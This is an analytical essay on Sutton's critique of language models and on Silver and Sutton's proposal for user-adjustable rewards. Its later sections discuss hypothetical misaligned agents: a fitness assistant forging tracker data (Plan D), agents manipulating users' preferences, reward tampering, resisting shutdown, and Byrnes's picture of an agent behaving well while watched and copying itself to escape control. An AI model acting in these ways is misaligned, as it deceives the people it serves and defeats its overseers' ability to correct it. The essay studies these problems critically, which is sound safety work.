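Sutton's main objection is that language models have no ground truth. In reinforcement learning, an agent can test a belief about what to do because the right action is the one that brings reward, but nothing defines the right thing to say in an ordinary conversation. He concludes that pretraining doesn't even supply prior knowledge, because a prior is an initial guess about the truth, which doesn't exist in this case.

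Sutton also denies that language models have goals. When Patel suggested that their goal is to predict the next token, Sutton replied that this isn't a real goal, because predicting a token doesn't change the world. He also thinks a language model can't be surprised. Patel pointed out that, if asked, a model will say how it expects a user to respond. Sutton accepted that it would answer, but said the model wouldn't change if the user then did something else.

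Patel's best counterexample was mathematics. Models had by then reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, so they seemed to have the goal of solving problems correctly. Sutton said maths was different because working out the consequences of assumptions is computation, whereas an agent has to learn how the physical world behaves. But he agreed that in maths a system can have the goal of finding a proof.

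This concession covers much of RLVR, because a verifier defines a right answer and training changes the policy when it gets the answer wrong. Sutton's points about goals and ground truth are therefore strong objections to a base model but much weaker ones to a reasoning model. The complaint that checked maths problems teach a model little about how the world responds to its actions still stands.

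In the 2026 podcast, Sutton explained the difference more precisely. In Go and formal maths, the agent doesn't have to discover how its environment works, because the rules give the next position and Lean gives the next state of the proof. He thinks the missing ability is learning a model of the environment from experience and then planning with it. He said, a little hesitantly, that the field had no instances of this. That is too strong, because his own essay with Silver cites DeepMind's work on mastering Atari games, Go, chess and shogi by planning with a learned model. Khurram Javed, his former student and co-founder of their company, Oak Lab, immediately narrowed the claim to models built from concepts the agent has discovered for itself.

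A learned model of the world is also part of Sutton's answer to the worry that rewards carry too little information. He told Patel that an agent learns from everything it senses, and that the reward is only a small but crucial part of this. His ideal agent has a policy, a value function, a way of perceiving its situation and a model of what its actions will cause. DeepSeek's version of RLVR trains the policy, but it has no value function and does not train the network to predict how the world will respond. The shortage of information is therefore a problem for RLVR in particular, and Sutton's ideal agent might avoid it.

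### Is imitation a form of reinforcement learning?

In his written reply, Patel argues that Sutton distinguishes too sharply between imitation and reinforcement learning. He describes imitation as reinforcement learning in which each episode lasts one token and the reward depends on how well the model predicted that token.

The mathematics partly supports him. Suppose the model gives the actual next token a probability p. If it picks a token at random according to its own probabilities and gets a reward of 1 for a match, its expected reward is p. Reinforcement learning adjusts the network in the direction that increases p fastest, while pretraining uses the direction that increases ln p fastest. The two are related by

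∇p = p × ∇ln p

where ∇ (the gradient) shows how a small change in each of the network's settings would affect the quantity after it. Both methods push in the same direction, but the push from reinforcement learning is smaller by a factor of p. For a token with a probability of 0.001, it is a thousand times weaker on average, because the model would pick that token only once in a thousand tries. Pretraining avoids the wait by showing the model the answer.

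In the one-token version, however, the model's prediction has no effect on how the training text continues. Sutton made this point in the interview when he said that tokens "come at you" and that predicting them doesn't influence them. Patel's comparison therefore works only for reinforcement learning in which actions have no consequences, whereas a grounded reward measures the consequences of actions.

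Patel's practical argument is stronger. He thinks it matters little whether a pretrained network contains a true world model or only a model of people, as long as the network helps the system start learning from ground truth. Developers have used reinforcement learning to train models that win olympiad medals and write whole applications, and he says they couldn't have done so from scratch. GRPO supports this claim because it needs occasional successes to learn from.

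The two also disagree about how people learn. Sutton said in the interview that squirrels don't go to school, and that what people share with other animals is more interesting than what sets them apart. Patel objected that no other animal can go to the moon or make semiconductors. Sutton answered that understanding a squirrel would take researchers almost all the way to understanding human intelligence. Patel then cited the anthropologist Joseph Henrich, who argues that nobody could work out alone how to hunt a seal in the Arctic and prepare it safely, so each generation has to copy its elders. Sutton accepted the account but called such learning a small addition to trial and error. If the aim is to build something that can do science, Patel has the stronger argument, because scientists depend heavily on what others have found.

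Sutton's objection to starting from human knowledge comes from his 2019 essay "The Bitter Lesson", in which he argued that methods able to use ever more computing have repeatedly overtaken methods built on human knowledge. He didn't claim that the human-knowledge approach must fail. He told Patel that researchers become locked into it, though he admitted that he was speculating about why. By 2026 he was saying that prior knowledge and learning ought to be friends. His objection rests on a historical pattern, which is a reason to watch for a better method but not a reason to think that language models can't be a useful start.

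### Models that stop learning when people use them

Javed was even more accommodating. He said developers could do as much pretraining and post-training as they liked, but he objected to models no longer learning once they are in use. Sutton described the usual practice as checking that a model's knowledge is correct and then freezing it.

They base their objection on what they call the big world hypothesis, which holds that the world is vastly more complex than any agent, not least because it contains many other agents. No training set or simulator can therefore cover everything a particular agent will need. In the interview, Patel gave the example of a new employee, who becomes useful by learning how the company works and what its clients prefer. Sutton replied that nobody could supply all that knowledge in advance.

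This objection applies to RLVR as much as to pretraining, because both normally end before release. A model can use information from earlier in a conversation without changing its network. Patel concedes that models trained with RLVR clearly can't keep learning quickly from their surroundings. He suspects that developers could add this ability fairly simply, for example by rewarding a model for deciding when to train itself on new material, but says he is agnostic about how well this would work.

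Two models from the coding company Cursor, Tab and Composer, are partial exceptions. When the podcast's hosts mentioned Cursor, Javed agreed that these models keep learning after release. As he understands it, Cursor collects data from many users and then updates the shared model all at once. That improves the model for everyone, but one user can't teach it something specific without competing with all the others.

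Updating a separate copy for each user is difficult because of catastrophic forgetting, in which training a network on something new damages what it learned earlier. Training on large batches from many users reduces the damage, but a single user supplies only one stream of examples. Sutton thinks the problem can be solved. He would give each of the network's weights its own learned rate of change, so that a new example would barely change most of them, and would keep adding new, randomly initialised units so that the network didn't lose its capacity to learn. He and Javed hope to combine these ideas over the next couple of years, but they described no results from a large language model. Javed doesn't think developers could apply the new algorithms to an existing model, because the network has to learn how to learn from the start of training. If he is right, they would have to train a new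 foundation model from scratch.

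## A reward function that the user can adjust

An agent that keeps learning from one person needs a reward that suits that person. Most people want several things from an assistant and change their minds about them, so an agent that pursues only step counts or exam marks won't be much use for long. Silver and Sutton address this by making the reward adjustable. They sketch a neural network that takes in the agent's interactions with the user and the environment and outputs a single number, the reward. This number might depend on heart rate, sleep and steps if the user asks to get fitter, or on exam results if the user asks to learn Spanish.

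Users also report how satisfied they are, and their feedback changes the network. Silver and Sutton call this bi-level optimisation, which means that one search runs inside another. They describe it only in words, but a natural way to write it is:

Inner level: choose the policy π that maximises E[R_w(g, x₁) + γR_w(g, x₂) + γ²R_w(g, x₃) + …]

Outer level: choose the settings w that maximise E[U(g, π_w)]

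Here g is the user's goal, x₁, x₂, … are what the agent and its sensors record at each step, and w is the settings of the reward network R. The inner search produces a policy, π_w, and U is the feedback the user gives after experiencing its effects. Silver and Sutton hope that a small amount of human data can direct a large amount of learning, because the inner search can run continuously on signals that require no human effort and the outer search needs only occasional feedback.

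### A fitness assistant

Suppose a fitness assistant's reward combines three scores: daily steps divided by 10,000, hours of sleep divided by 8, and the result of 70 minus the resting heart rate, divided by 10. Plan A leads to 9,000 steps, seven and a half hours of sleep and a resting heart rate of 65. Plan B overtrains the user and leads to 20,000 steps, five hours of sleep and a resting heart rate of 62.

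| | Steps | Sleep | Heart rate | Reward with equal weights | Reward after complaints |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plan A | 0.90 | 0.94 | 0.50 | 0.78 | 0.83 |
| Plan B | 2.00 | 0.63 | 0.80 | 1.14 | 0.74 |

With equal weights, the agent chooses Plan B. When the user complains of exhaustion, the outer level changes the weights to 0.05 for steps, 0.70 for sleep and 0.25 for heart rate. Plan A now earns more reward, so the agent switches to it.

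The example gives some support to the hope that a little feedback goes a long way. Taking one plan's scores from the other's shows that Plan A wins whenever

0.31 × w_sleep > 1.10 × w_steps + 0.30 × w_heart

Only about 11 per cent of the possible ways to divide the weight between the three scores meet this condition, so a single complaint rules out most of them. But one that remains gives all the weight to sleep, which would make a poor fitness plan.

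The essay leaves open most of what a designer would need to know to build the outer level:

- Whose feedback counts? A Spanish tutor has a pupil, but it may also have a parent who pays and a teacher who sets the exam.
- How often should the reward change? After one day of Plan B, the user may be delighted with 20,000 steps, and the exhaustion may take weeks to appear.
- How does the outer level learn? "I'm tired" doesn't say which weight is wrong. Feedback depends on the weights only through the behaviour they produce, so testing new weights means letting the agent act on them for a while.
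- What protects other people? If the assistant recommends a treadmill at five in the morning, the neighbour downstairs loses sleep, but neither the signals nor the user's feedback need include the neighbour.

There is also the question of whether complaints arrive before a bad reward has done serious harm.

### When the user's feedback is the reward

In a footnote, Silver and Sutton describe the same arrangement another way. Human feedback could be the agent's only real objective, and the agent would build its own combination of heart rate, sleep and steps, which they call an intrinsic reward, to earn it. This version is closer to the 2021 hypothesis because it again has a single reward.

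The two versions give the agent different incentives. In the first, the fitness assistant's reward depends on steps, sleep and heart rate. A complaint doesn't directly lower that reward and matters only because it leads to a change in the weights. Until the weights change, the assistant keeps recommending Plan B to an exhausted user.

In the second version, the complaint itself lowers the agent's reward. An agent that can predict the complaint therefore has a reason to drop Plan B, even if nobody has adjusted anything. It has just as much reason to persuade the user that exhaustion is a sign of progress, if that would produce a better rating. An agent of the first kind would have reason to do this only if it planned far enough ahead to see that complaints change its weights. The essay presents the two descriptions as interchangeable, but a developer would have to choose between them.

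Either version has much in common with RLHF. The main difference is the network's input. An RLHF reward model receives only a prompt and an answer, so it gives an exercise plan the same score whether the person who followed it got fitter or got injured. The essay's network would also receive the heart rate and sleep data recorded afterwards. It would adapt to one person too, whereas an RLHF reward model usually reflects the choices of many raters.

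In both cases, though, training pushes the policy toward whatever a learned network rates highly, including anything it rates too highly. Silver and Sutton rely on later feedback to correct these errors and don't mention anything like RLHF's penalty for moving away from the original model.

### Where the idea came from

The footnote cites *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning* (Chentanez, Barto and Singh, 2004), which aimed to have agents learn useful skills before anyone set them a task, as children do in play. Descriptions of reinforcement learning usually place the source of reward in the environment. The paper moved it inside the "organism", next to the learner, on the grounds that an animal's brain produces its own reward signals.

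Their agent lived in a simulated playroom with a light switch, a ball, a bell, blocks that turned music on and off, and a toy monkey. It earned an intrinsic reward for any change in light or sound that it had failed to predict:

intrinsic reward = τ × (1 − P)

P is the probability that the agent had assigned to the event, and τ is a constant. The reward for an event with a P of 0.9 was therefore a tenth of the reward for one with a P of zero. As the agent learned to work the light switch, the reward for doing so faded and it moved on to something harder. The monkey cried out only if the bell rang while the music was on and the room was dark, and making this happen could take 14 actions. The agent learned to do it fairly quickly once it had the simpler skills.

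*Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning* only partly supports the footnote. Its agent used an intrinsic reward, but the designers decided in advance which events counted as interesting, and user feedback never changed the reward formula.

A closer ancestor is the optimal reward problem, in which a designer judges an agent by one standard and chooses which reward to build into it. *Where Do Rewards Come From?* (Singh, Lewis and Barto, 2009) defined the best reward as the one that gives an agent learning from it the highest expected fitness. This has the same form as the outer level above, with fitness F in place of the user's feedback U. *Strong Mitigation* (Bratman, Singh and colleagues) later described the arrangement as a search for a good policy nested inside a search for a good reward.

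Singh and colleagues showed why the two standards might differ. Their agent moved around a small grid with food in one corner and water in another. Its fitness rose by one for every step on which it wasn't hungry. Drinking added nothing to fitness, but the agent couldn't eat while it was thirsty. They tried 3,240 reward functions over lifetimes of 75,000 steps. The best one penalised thirst, even though the fitness measure ignored it. The size of the penalty mattered a great deal, because agents rewarded too much for avoiding thirst neglected to eat. So a useful reward can include things the designer doesn't value for their own sake, but finding the right penalty took an exhaustive search.

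This helps because real agents have limits. Sorg, Singh and Lewis (2010), in *Internal Rewards Mitigate Agent Boundedness*, simulated a bird that looked for worms and could see one only when it was on the same square. When rewarded only for eating, which was exactly what the designer wanted, the bird ate fewer than two worms in 200,000 steps. With an added reward for doing things it hadn't done recently, it ate about 14,900. A bird that moved at random ate about 1,200.

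In another experiment, the bird could see the worm but could plan only a limited number of moves ahead. The extra reward helped birds that planned a moderate distance ahead, but made no difference to those that could plan the eight moves needed to reach any worm. Sorg and colleagues conjecture that, in general, the more capable an agent is, the less it gains from an internal reward that differs from its designer's.

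If that holds outside small grids, the choice between the essay's two versions matters more. In one version, the mix of heart rate and sleep is the agent's actual reward and stays so however capable the agent becomes. In the other, feedback is the real reward and the mix is only a means to it, so a very capable agent would have little use for the mix and could pursue good ratings directly. In that version, the grounded signals that are meant to keep the agent in touch with reality would have the least influence on the most capable agents.

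*On Learning Intrinsic Rewards for Policy Gradient Methods* (Zheng, Oh and Singh, 2018) replaced exhaustive search with gradual adjustment. The policy learned to maximise the task's reward plus an intrinsic reward, while a second process adjusted the intrinsic reward so that the policy would earn more of the task's reward. This two-level system worked, but its outer level learned from the task's reward, which is much easier to learn from than a person's occasional remarks.

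### Language models that write rewards

Since then, researchers have used language models for the outer level. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design*, an October 2026 study from the University of Edinburgh and Anthropic, describes the usual loop. A language model writes several reward functions as short programs, and the system trains a policy on each. It then evaluates the results, keeps the best reward and asks the model to improve it. In one run, a method called Eureka wrote eight rewards for a simulated robot arm that had to press a button. The resulting policies' success rates ranged from 0 to 89 per cent.

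The study compared six published methods on simulated robots, giving each the same amount of policy training. REvolve did best overall, and the other five were hard to tell apart. The researchers also tested 30 design choices, such as how much history to show the language model, and found that only four clearly helped, all of them simple. One was to keep the version of a policy that scored highest on its own reward during training. The researchers then combined a few simple choices to build two new methods, which outperformed the published ones they were based on or compared with. One of the new methods did not use the benchmark's scores and relied instead on a model that judged images of the robot.

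Repeated revision brought smaller and smaller gains. The study suggests this happened because most of the rewards were weighted sums, like the fitness assistant's, and later rounds mainly changed the weights rather than what was measured.

Two of the authors then watched videos of the trained robots and rated whether each had done its task and whether it had done so naturally. The sample is very small, but some of the failures are hard to dispute. Among 67 policies trained to make a humanoid robot walk or crawl, nine earned more than 75 per cent of the benchmark's own reward, and the raters judged all nine unnatural. A robot meant to scratch a patient's itch scored well while pressing on the simulated arm with more than 3,000 newtons of force, roughly the weight of 300 kilograms.

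In these experiments, the outer level's target was either a benchmark score or a model's assessment of images, and neither measured everything that mattered. The raters' judgements of success correlated closely with the benchmark for simple arm movements (0.78) but only weakly for robots that assist patients (0.36), partly because contact force isn't visible in a video. This supports Silver and Sutton's preference for feedback from people who experience the consequences, since a real patient would have felt the force.

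But such feedback is slow to collect. The study's full search used 40 policy trainings, which a simulator can run in parallel and restart at will. If a fitness assistant needed four weeks to test each candidate reward on its user, testing 40 candidates would take about three years.

### Can one number represent several values?

All these methods ultimately give the agent a single number as its reward. Vamplew and colleagues think this is a mistake and that the agent should receive a separate reward for each objective. "Reward Is Enough" says a single number can represent a weighted combination of objectives, but Vamplew and colleagues reply that, for some good compromises, no choice of weights gives them the highest total.

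The fitness assistant has this problem. Suppose a Plan C keeps the user in bed for ten hours, with 2,000 steps a day and a resting heart rate of 68. It scores 0.20 on steps, 1.25 on sleep and 0.20 on heart rate, so with the corrected weights it earns about 0.94 and beats Plan A's 0.83. Changing the weights doesn't help, because the average of Plans B and C is 1.10, 0.94 and 0.50, which equals Plan A on sleep and heart rate and beats it on steps. So if steps count for anything, at least one of B and C will always earn more than A, though most people would want A.

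This is a good objection to weighted sums, but a reward that is a single number doesn't have to be a weighted sum. If the reward ignored any sleep beyond eight hours, Plan C would earn only 0.76 with the corrected weights and Plan A would win. The essay's neural network could learn a limit like that if the feedback led it to change the shape of the reward as well as the weights.

Strict priorities are harder to represent. A user with a heart condition might refuse any extra risk of a heart attack, whatever the gain in fitness. No finite penalty for heart attacks can make an agent follow that rule. Even with a penalty of a million points, the agent will accept a risk of just under one in ten million in return for 0.1 points of fitness. Vamplew and colleagues are right that a single number can't express such strict priorities, although few people live by them, since even a walk to the shops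 carries some risk.

The most practical argument from Vamplew and colleagues is that an agent can adapt faster to a user's change of mind if it keeps the objectives separate. An agent that has learned only that Plan A is worth 0.78 and Plan B 1.14 has to relearn both values when the weights change. If it has kept a separate prediction for each score, it can immediately calculate the new values, 0.83 and 0.74. This matters a lot because the essay's proposal depends on frequent changes to the reward. Silver and Sutton could reply that their agent's world model would predict the individual signals, and that the agent could apply the new weights to those predictions. But that would mean keeping the objectives separate inside the agent, which is much of what Vamplew and colleagues recommend.

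Vamplew and colleagues also point out that animals have separate drives for food, water and company, and that the value of food relative to water changes with hunger and thirst. That alone doesn't rule out a single reward, because a single number can depend on the animal's condition, as it did for the hungry and thirsty agent on the grid.

Finally, Vamplew and colleagues point out that people disagree about values. The engineers who decide how a self-driving car balances travel time, energy and the risk of injury are probably not ethicists, and other people will live with the results. Nobody should expect the engineers to get the balance right the first time. So Vamplew and colleagues propose a cycle in which the agent learns good policies for many possible trade-offs and acts on one of them, and an overseer then reviews the outcome and changes the trade-off or adds an objective.

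This closely resembles the outer level that Silver and Sutton later proposed, except that the overseer can see which objectives the agent gave up for which others. The agent could also recognise a trade-off it has never faced. If a parrot got loose in an automated factory, for example, the system might detect that it had never had to weigh an animal's safety against production, and could shut down safely if it couldn't reach a responsible person.

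### What a step-by-step reward can express

Most reinforcement learning uses a Markov reward, which depends only on the current situation and action and ignores how the agent got there. Abel, Dabney and colleagues proved in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (2021) that such rewards cannot express some tasks, such as moving in the same direction across a grid, whichever direction the agent picks.

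A user who wants exactly one walk a day, in the morning or the evening, has the same problem. Suppose a morning walk earns m, an evening walk earns e, and staying in earns nothing. The two acceptable days earn m and e, while the two unacceptable days, with both walks or neither, earn m + e and 0. Both pairs total m + e, so no values of m and e can make each acceptable day earn more than each unacceptable one.

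The solution is to make the reward depend on earlier events, so that it rewards an evening walk only if the user hasn't already been out. The essay's network could compute such a reward because it takes in a record of interactions, not just the latest one.

Abel and colleagues also found an efficient procedure that takes a task and a fully specified environment, and either constructs a suitable Markov reward or reports that none exists. They tried it on random tasks in tiny environments, and under nearly all the conditions they tested, some tasks had no suitable reward. They also proved that a task can have a suitable reward in each of several environments without having one that works in all of them. This supports adjusting the reward to each user's circumstances, since a designer who doesn't know which environment the agent will work in may be unable to write one reward that suits every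 possibility.

Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, asked what a person's preferences must be like for a Markov reward to capture them. They found five conditions:

1. For any two prospects, the person prefers one or is indifferent between them.
2. Preferences don't go round in circles. Anyone who prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C.
3. If the person prefers A to B, they still do when each comes with the same chance of getting C instead.
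4. If B falls between A and C in value, there is some gamble between A and C that the person finds exactly as attractive as B.
5. Adding the same first step to two possible futures can shrink the difference between them, but can't reverse which is better.

The first four are the standard conditions of expected utility theory, and guarantee that a number u can represent how good each complete history is. The fifth makes it possible to build up that number one step at a time:

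u(t followed by h) = r(t) + γ(t) × u(h)

Here t is the first step, h is everything after it, r is the reward for a step, and γ(t) is a discount between 0 and 1 that may vary with the step. The user who wants one walk a day violates the fifth condition, because a walk in the morning reverses their preference about walking in the evening. If only the first four conditions hold, a single reward can still work, but it may have to depend on everything that has happened so far.

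Some ordinary goals violate the other conditions. Suppose a user wants to be as fit as possible while averaging at least seven hours of sleep. A plan with a fitness score of 5 and seven hours of sleep is acceptable, while one with a score of 10 and six hours is not. Now suppose the user replaces each plan with a coin toss between that plan and complete rest, which scores 0 and allows eight hours. The first toss averages a score of 2.5 and seven and a half hours of sleep, and the second averages 5 and seven hours. Both are acceptable, so the user now prefers the second toss, and this reversal violates the third condition. Bowling and colleagues use a similar example to show that goals with a limit on an average can fall outside their theorem.

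Bowling and colleagues accept that a set of separate rewards can express more than a single one, but any goal gained this way violates at least one of the theorem's conditions. Whether the fault lies in the goal or in the conditions is a matter of judgement. A budget for sleep seems sensible, so the theorem is better as a test of which goals suit a single reward than as a reason to think that all goals do. Bowling and colleagues also reply to the psychological evidence that people make inconsistent choices, saying that how people behave when they pursue a goal is separate from how they express it. That is fair when a designer writes the goal down carefully, but the essay's outer level would learn from users' reactions, which may well be inconsistent.

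The conditions are even harder to meet when several people share an agent. Suppose a family's robot has time for only one of cooking, cleaning and playing with the baby. One parent ranks these cook, clean, play. The other ranks them clean, play, cook, and a grandparent ranks them play, cook, clean. Two of the three prefer cooking to cleaning, two prefer cleaning to playing, and two prefer playing to cooking. These majorities form a cycle, so no reward can satisfy all three. The family can take turns or give one person's opinion more weight, but it has to agree on that rule before the outer level has anything to maximise.

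## Whether a bad reward can be corrected in time

Even a family that agrees on whose opinion counts will probably give its robot the wrong reward at first. Silver and Sutton expect such mistakes, and they argue that an adjustable reward is safer than a fixed one because people can correct it. Their example is the philosopher Nick Bostrom's thought experiment about an AI whose only goal is to make paperclips and which turns the whole planet into them. In the essay's version, people become alarmed as the paperclips pile up, their alarm changes the reward, and the agent stops before using up the Earth's resources.

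### What the argument needs

The essay makes this argument in a few sentences, but it depends on five premises:

1. When the agent does harm, people show concern.
2. They show it before the harm becomes irreversible.
3. Their concern changes the reward.
4. Meanwhile, the agent neither hides the harm nor resists the change.
5. At least one of the rewards the system could switch to leads to acceptable behaviour.

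Silver and Sutton claim only that people can "often" correct a bad reward this way. They compare it to how people set goals for each other and revise them when somebody exploits them, and they concede that in both cases there is "no guarantee of perfect alignment". They also accept that people will have fewer chances to step in when agents act alone for long periods. A correction that usually works is good enough for a fitness assistant, but it is much less reassuring for an agent that could use up the Earth, because a single failure would be irreversible.

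Steven Byrnes, who works full-time on how to give reinforcement learning agents safe motivations, criticized the essay in detail in April 2025 in *“The Era of Experience” has an unsolved technical alignment problem*. He agrees that powerful AI will eventually learn mainly by reinforcement, but he thinks the essay's plan would produce an agent that cooperates only as long as cooperating benefits it. He doesn't claim to have a better plan, and says nobody else has one either.

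### Harm without complaints

The user in the fitness example complained because exhaustion is unpleasant, but some harms also change the person who would have to complain. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote et al., 2024) describes Alice, who asks her assistant to help her eat well and to refuse any later request for junk food. The assistant has learned that soothing her worries about her health satisfies her more than nagging does, so it supports her bad habits. Alice is truly satisfied with the result, so the first premise fails even though the assistant didn't force her to do anything.

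To study such cases, Carroll and colleagues let the reward depend on the user's state of mind, which the agent's actions can change. In their simplest example, Bob doesn't want to see conspiracy theories and rates the first one at −100. Seeing it turns him into a conspiracy theorist, who rates each further one at +100. Over H steps, his ratings add up to

−100 + 100 × (H − 1)

This is 0 after two steps and 100 after three. An agent that maximises the sum of Bob's ratings will therefore convert him if it plans at least three steps ahead.

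Carroll and colleagues also prove a more general result for a simplified world in which the user has two possible states of mind and can't return to the first after leaving it. If the average long-run reward in the second state is higher than the best the agent could achieve by keeping the user in the first, an agent that plans far enough ahead will always cause the change. This is a problem for agents that are meant to plan over months or years. An agent that looks only one step ahead has the opposite weakness. It will choose clickbait, which gets a good reaction now but loses the user's trust later.

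The obvious remedy is to decide which of the user's successive opinions should count. Carroll and colleagues compared eight ways to do this and found a flaw in each:

| Whose judgement counts | What can go wrong |
|---|---|
| The user's, at each moment | The agent gains by making the user easier to please |
| The user's, at the end | Any influence pays if the user ends up content |
| The user's, at the start | The agent can hold the user to views they would have outgrown |
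| The views the user would have had without the AI | The agent can't help the user reach better views, and may still influence them badly |
| The user's at each moment, with all influence forbidden | Doing nothing is often the only option left |
| The user's immediate reaction only | Clickbait still pays, and the agent is less capable |
| One state of mind that somebody picks as the correct one | Somebody has to pick it, and pursuing its goals can still change the user |
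| Every state of mind the user could reach, all of which must prefer the result to inaction | Inaction may be the only thing they all accept |

The third row has another problem. Suppose Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, but he would hate the life once he had it. An agent that serves his original wish will push him into poetry and keep him there even though he is miserable.

Silver and Sutton's outer level most resembles the first two rows, because it learns from what users report after the agent has affected them. Carroll and colleagues remain cautiously optimistic, since people help each other acceptably without settling which of a friend's past or future selves should decide. But friends, unlike the agent, are not trained to do whatever produces the best rating.

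### Harm that comes before the complaint

An agent is rewarded only for what it has already done. When it chooses between plans, it relies on its value function, which may be wrong about situations the agent has never encountered. Goal misgeneralisation occurs when an agent in a new situation pursues a goal other than the one its reward expressed.

Byrnes gives the example of a highly addictive drug, which many people refuse to try, even though it would be very rewarding, because they don't want to become addicts. Some alcoholics go further and take disulfiram, a medicine that makes drinking unpleasant, which amounts to editing their own reward. This is sensible from the person's point of view, but a designer who had chosen the original reward would see an agent avoiding what it was supposed to seek and changing the reward it was given.

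For an agent that keeps learning, most of these errors correct themselves, because the rewards that follow its actions improve its value function. Byrnes's *Foom & Doom 2* (June 2025) names two exceptions. One is an irreversible action, such as creating another AI or permanently changing the agent's own reward function. The other is deliberate avoidance, since an agent that never tries something can't find out that it was wrong about it. Self-correction partly supports the essay's case, because a model that stops learning on release would go on repeating mistakes that a continual learner would fix. But it doesn't save the second premise, because that premise is about irreversible harm.

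Theory gives the essay more support when harm builds up slowly and visibly. In *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (2020), Simon Zhuang and Dylan Hadfield-Menell modelled a person who cares about several things that compete for limited resources, and an agent whose objective includes only some of them. They found conditions under which pursuing the incomplete objective indefinitely makes the person's overall situation arbitrarily bad. Letting the person update the objective over time can produce better results. Correcting the fitness assistant's Plan B is a small example of this. But the agent in their model cannot interfere with the updates, so the result shows that correction can work if the fourth premise is true.

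### A fraud that new weights can't fix

So far, the fitness assistant's measurements have at least been accurate. Byrnes imagines an assistant that takes the step tracker away from the user and attaches it to a paint shaker. We can extend his example with a Plan D, in which the assistant forges all the tracker's data and reports 21,000 steps, nine hours of sleep and a resting heart rate of 60 while the user sits on the sofa.

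| | Steps | Sleep | Heart rate | Reward with equal weights | Reward after corrections |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plan A (moderate exercise) | 0.90 | 0.94 | 0.50 | 0.78 | 0.83 |
| Plan B (overtraining) | 2.00 | 0.63 | 0.80 | 1.14 | 0.74 |
| Plan C (ten hours in bed) | 0.20 | 1.25 | 0.20 | 0.55 | 0.76 |
| Plan D (forged data) | 2.10 | 1.13 | 1.00 | 1.41 | 1.06 |

The last column uses the weights set after the user's complaints and ignores any sleep beyond eight hours. Those corrections fixed the problems with Plans B and C, but not the problem with Plan D. Plan D beats Plans A and B on every score, so it gets a higher reward than either under any positive weights. Once extra sleep stops counting, the same is true against Plan C.

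This is a small version of Byrnes's reply to bi-level optimisation. He pictures two big red buttons, marked "good" and "bad", and a second learning system that uses them to set the weights on a hundred measurements. If every setting gives a capable agent a reason to do something dangerous, a clever method for choosing among them doesn't help. He calls the range of choices a "100-dimensional snake pit", though he admits he is guessing how Silver and Sutton would build the system.

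Plan D fails if the user is likely enough to notice the fraud. Suppose the agent's reward is corrected to zero when the user discovers it. The agent will still prefer Plan D to Plan A unless it expects the chance of discovery to be above about 22 per cent. If the penalty for discovery is ten points, a chance of about 2 per cent is enough to deter the agent. However, a larger penalty also gives it more reason to hide the fraud well.

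The reward could also penalise implausible readings, such as 21,000 steps every day from someone who used to walk 5,000. That would catch crude forgeries, but a careful agent could report 12,000 steps, eight hours of sleep and a heart rate of 62, and still earn 0.96, more than Plan A earns. A better check is a measurement the agent can't tamper with, such as a timed run in front of a trainer.

Whether the fifth premise holds therefore depends on what the agent can do. An assistant that can only send messages can't alter the tracker's data, so the corrected reward may serve its user well. The same reward could be bad for an agent with access to the user's phone. Byrnes challenges anyone to write down a reward for human well-being and promises to show how an agent could exploit it. His challenge puts the burden on the designers, where it probably belongs, but it doesn't prove that every reward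 fails.

One commenter on Byrnes's post thought that human feedback would prevent the behavior in his examples, which include an assistant that forces its user to exercise on pain of death. The commenter reasoned that an agent that is still learning lacks the power to force anyone to do anything, so its early attempts would bring complaints and it would learn not to try. Byrnes answered that a chess program also learns early that losing its queen is bad, yet a good one later discovers when a queen sacrifice wins. The comparison is imperfect because a chess program can safely try thousands of sacrifices, while an assistant that bullies its user once may not be able to try again. A good world model would make the two cases more similar by letting the agent predict the results of bullying before trying it.

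### Agents that plan around correction

Researchers routinely correct bad rewards. They train an agent, watch what it does, and if they don't like it, they switch it off, change the reward or the environment, and start again. In one well-known case, a program playing the boat-racing game CoastRunners collected points by driving its boat in circles instead of following the course. Rewarding the program for passing waypoints along the course might have fixed that.

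Byrnes expects this loop of training and fixing to keep working for quite a while and to make a lot of money for the companies that use it. He thinks it will fail once an agent plans well enough to treat its own correction as an obstacle to plan around, the way a person packs a lunch because the cafeteria might be closed. Such an agent could behave well while people were watching and copy itself to other computers so nobody could switch it off.

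The fitness example shows why an agent might do this. With equal weights, Plan B earns 1.14 a day and Plan A earns 0.78. Suppose the assistant can foresee that a complaint will change the weights and make it switch from B to A. What it does about this depends on how it values the future:

- If it judges the future by its present reward, the correction costs it 0.36 a day. It has a reason to hide the exhaustion or talk the user out of complaining.
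- If it judges the future by whatever reward it will have by then, it prefers changes that make the reward easier to earn. Persuading the user to count only steps would raise Plan B's reward to 2.00.
- If it plans as though its reward will never change, it has no reason either to resist a correction or to encourage one.

Everitt, Hutter and colleagues analysed designs of these kinds in *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (2021). Reward tampering is a form of reward hacking in which the agent interferes with the process that produces its reward. They found that an agent of the third kind has no incentive to tamper with its reward function or to protect it from change. But such an agent has to stay wrong about its own future, and one with the kind of world model that Silver and Sutton want would soon learn that complaints change its reward.

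Even a shutdown button, which is a simpler correction than a new set of weights, is hard to get right. Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues studied one in *Corrigibility* (2015), named after the field's term for accepting correction. An agent that expects to achieve more by carrying on than by shutting down has a reason to keep people away from the button. If it values shutting down more, it has a reason to press the button itself or frighten somebody into pressing it. Making the two outcomes equal in value removes both incentives, but then the agent has no reason to keep the button working or to build one into any successor. The researchers didn't find a design that met all their requirements.

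Cohen, Hutter and Osborne (2022) argued in *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward* that a capable agent would try to take control of its reward signal. They imagine a box that displays a number for how well the world is going, and a camera that reads the number and sends it to the agent as its reward. The agent's experience fits equally well with the reward coming from the number on the box or from whatever number is in front of the camera. The agent can test which is right by holding a piece of paper with a high number on it in front of the camera. If its reward rises, it has a reason to stop anybody from removing the paper. The conclusion depends on several assumptions, including that the agent plans extremely well and that the experiment loses it little reward.

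Byrnes doesn't think an agent has to want the reward signal itself. If people reward an agent by pressing a button, he expects it to want the button pressed. It may know that short-circuiting the wire behind the wall would trigger the reward and still not want to do it, just as a person can understand how cocaine works and still decline it. But the agent would probably take control of the button if it could, so people would lose control of the reward on either account.

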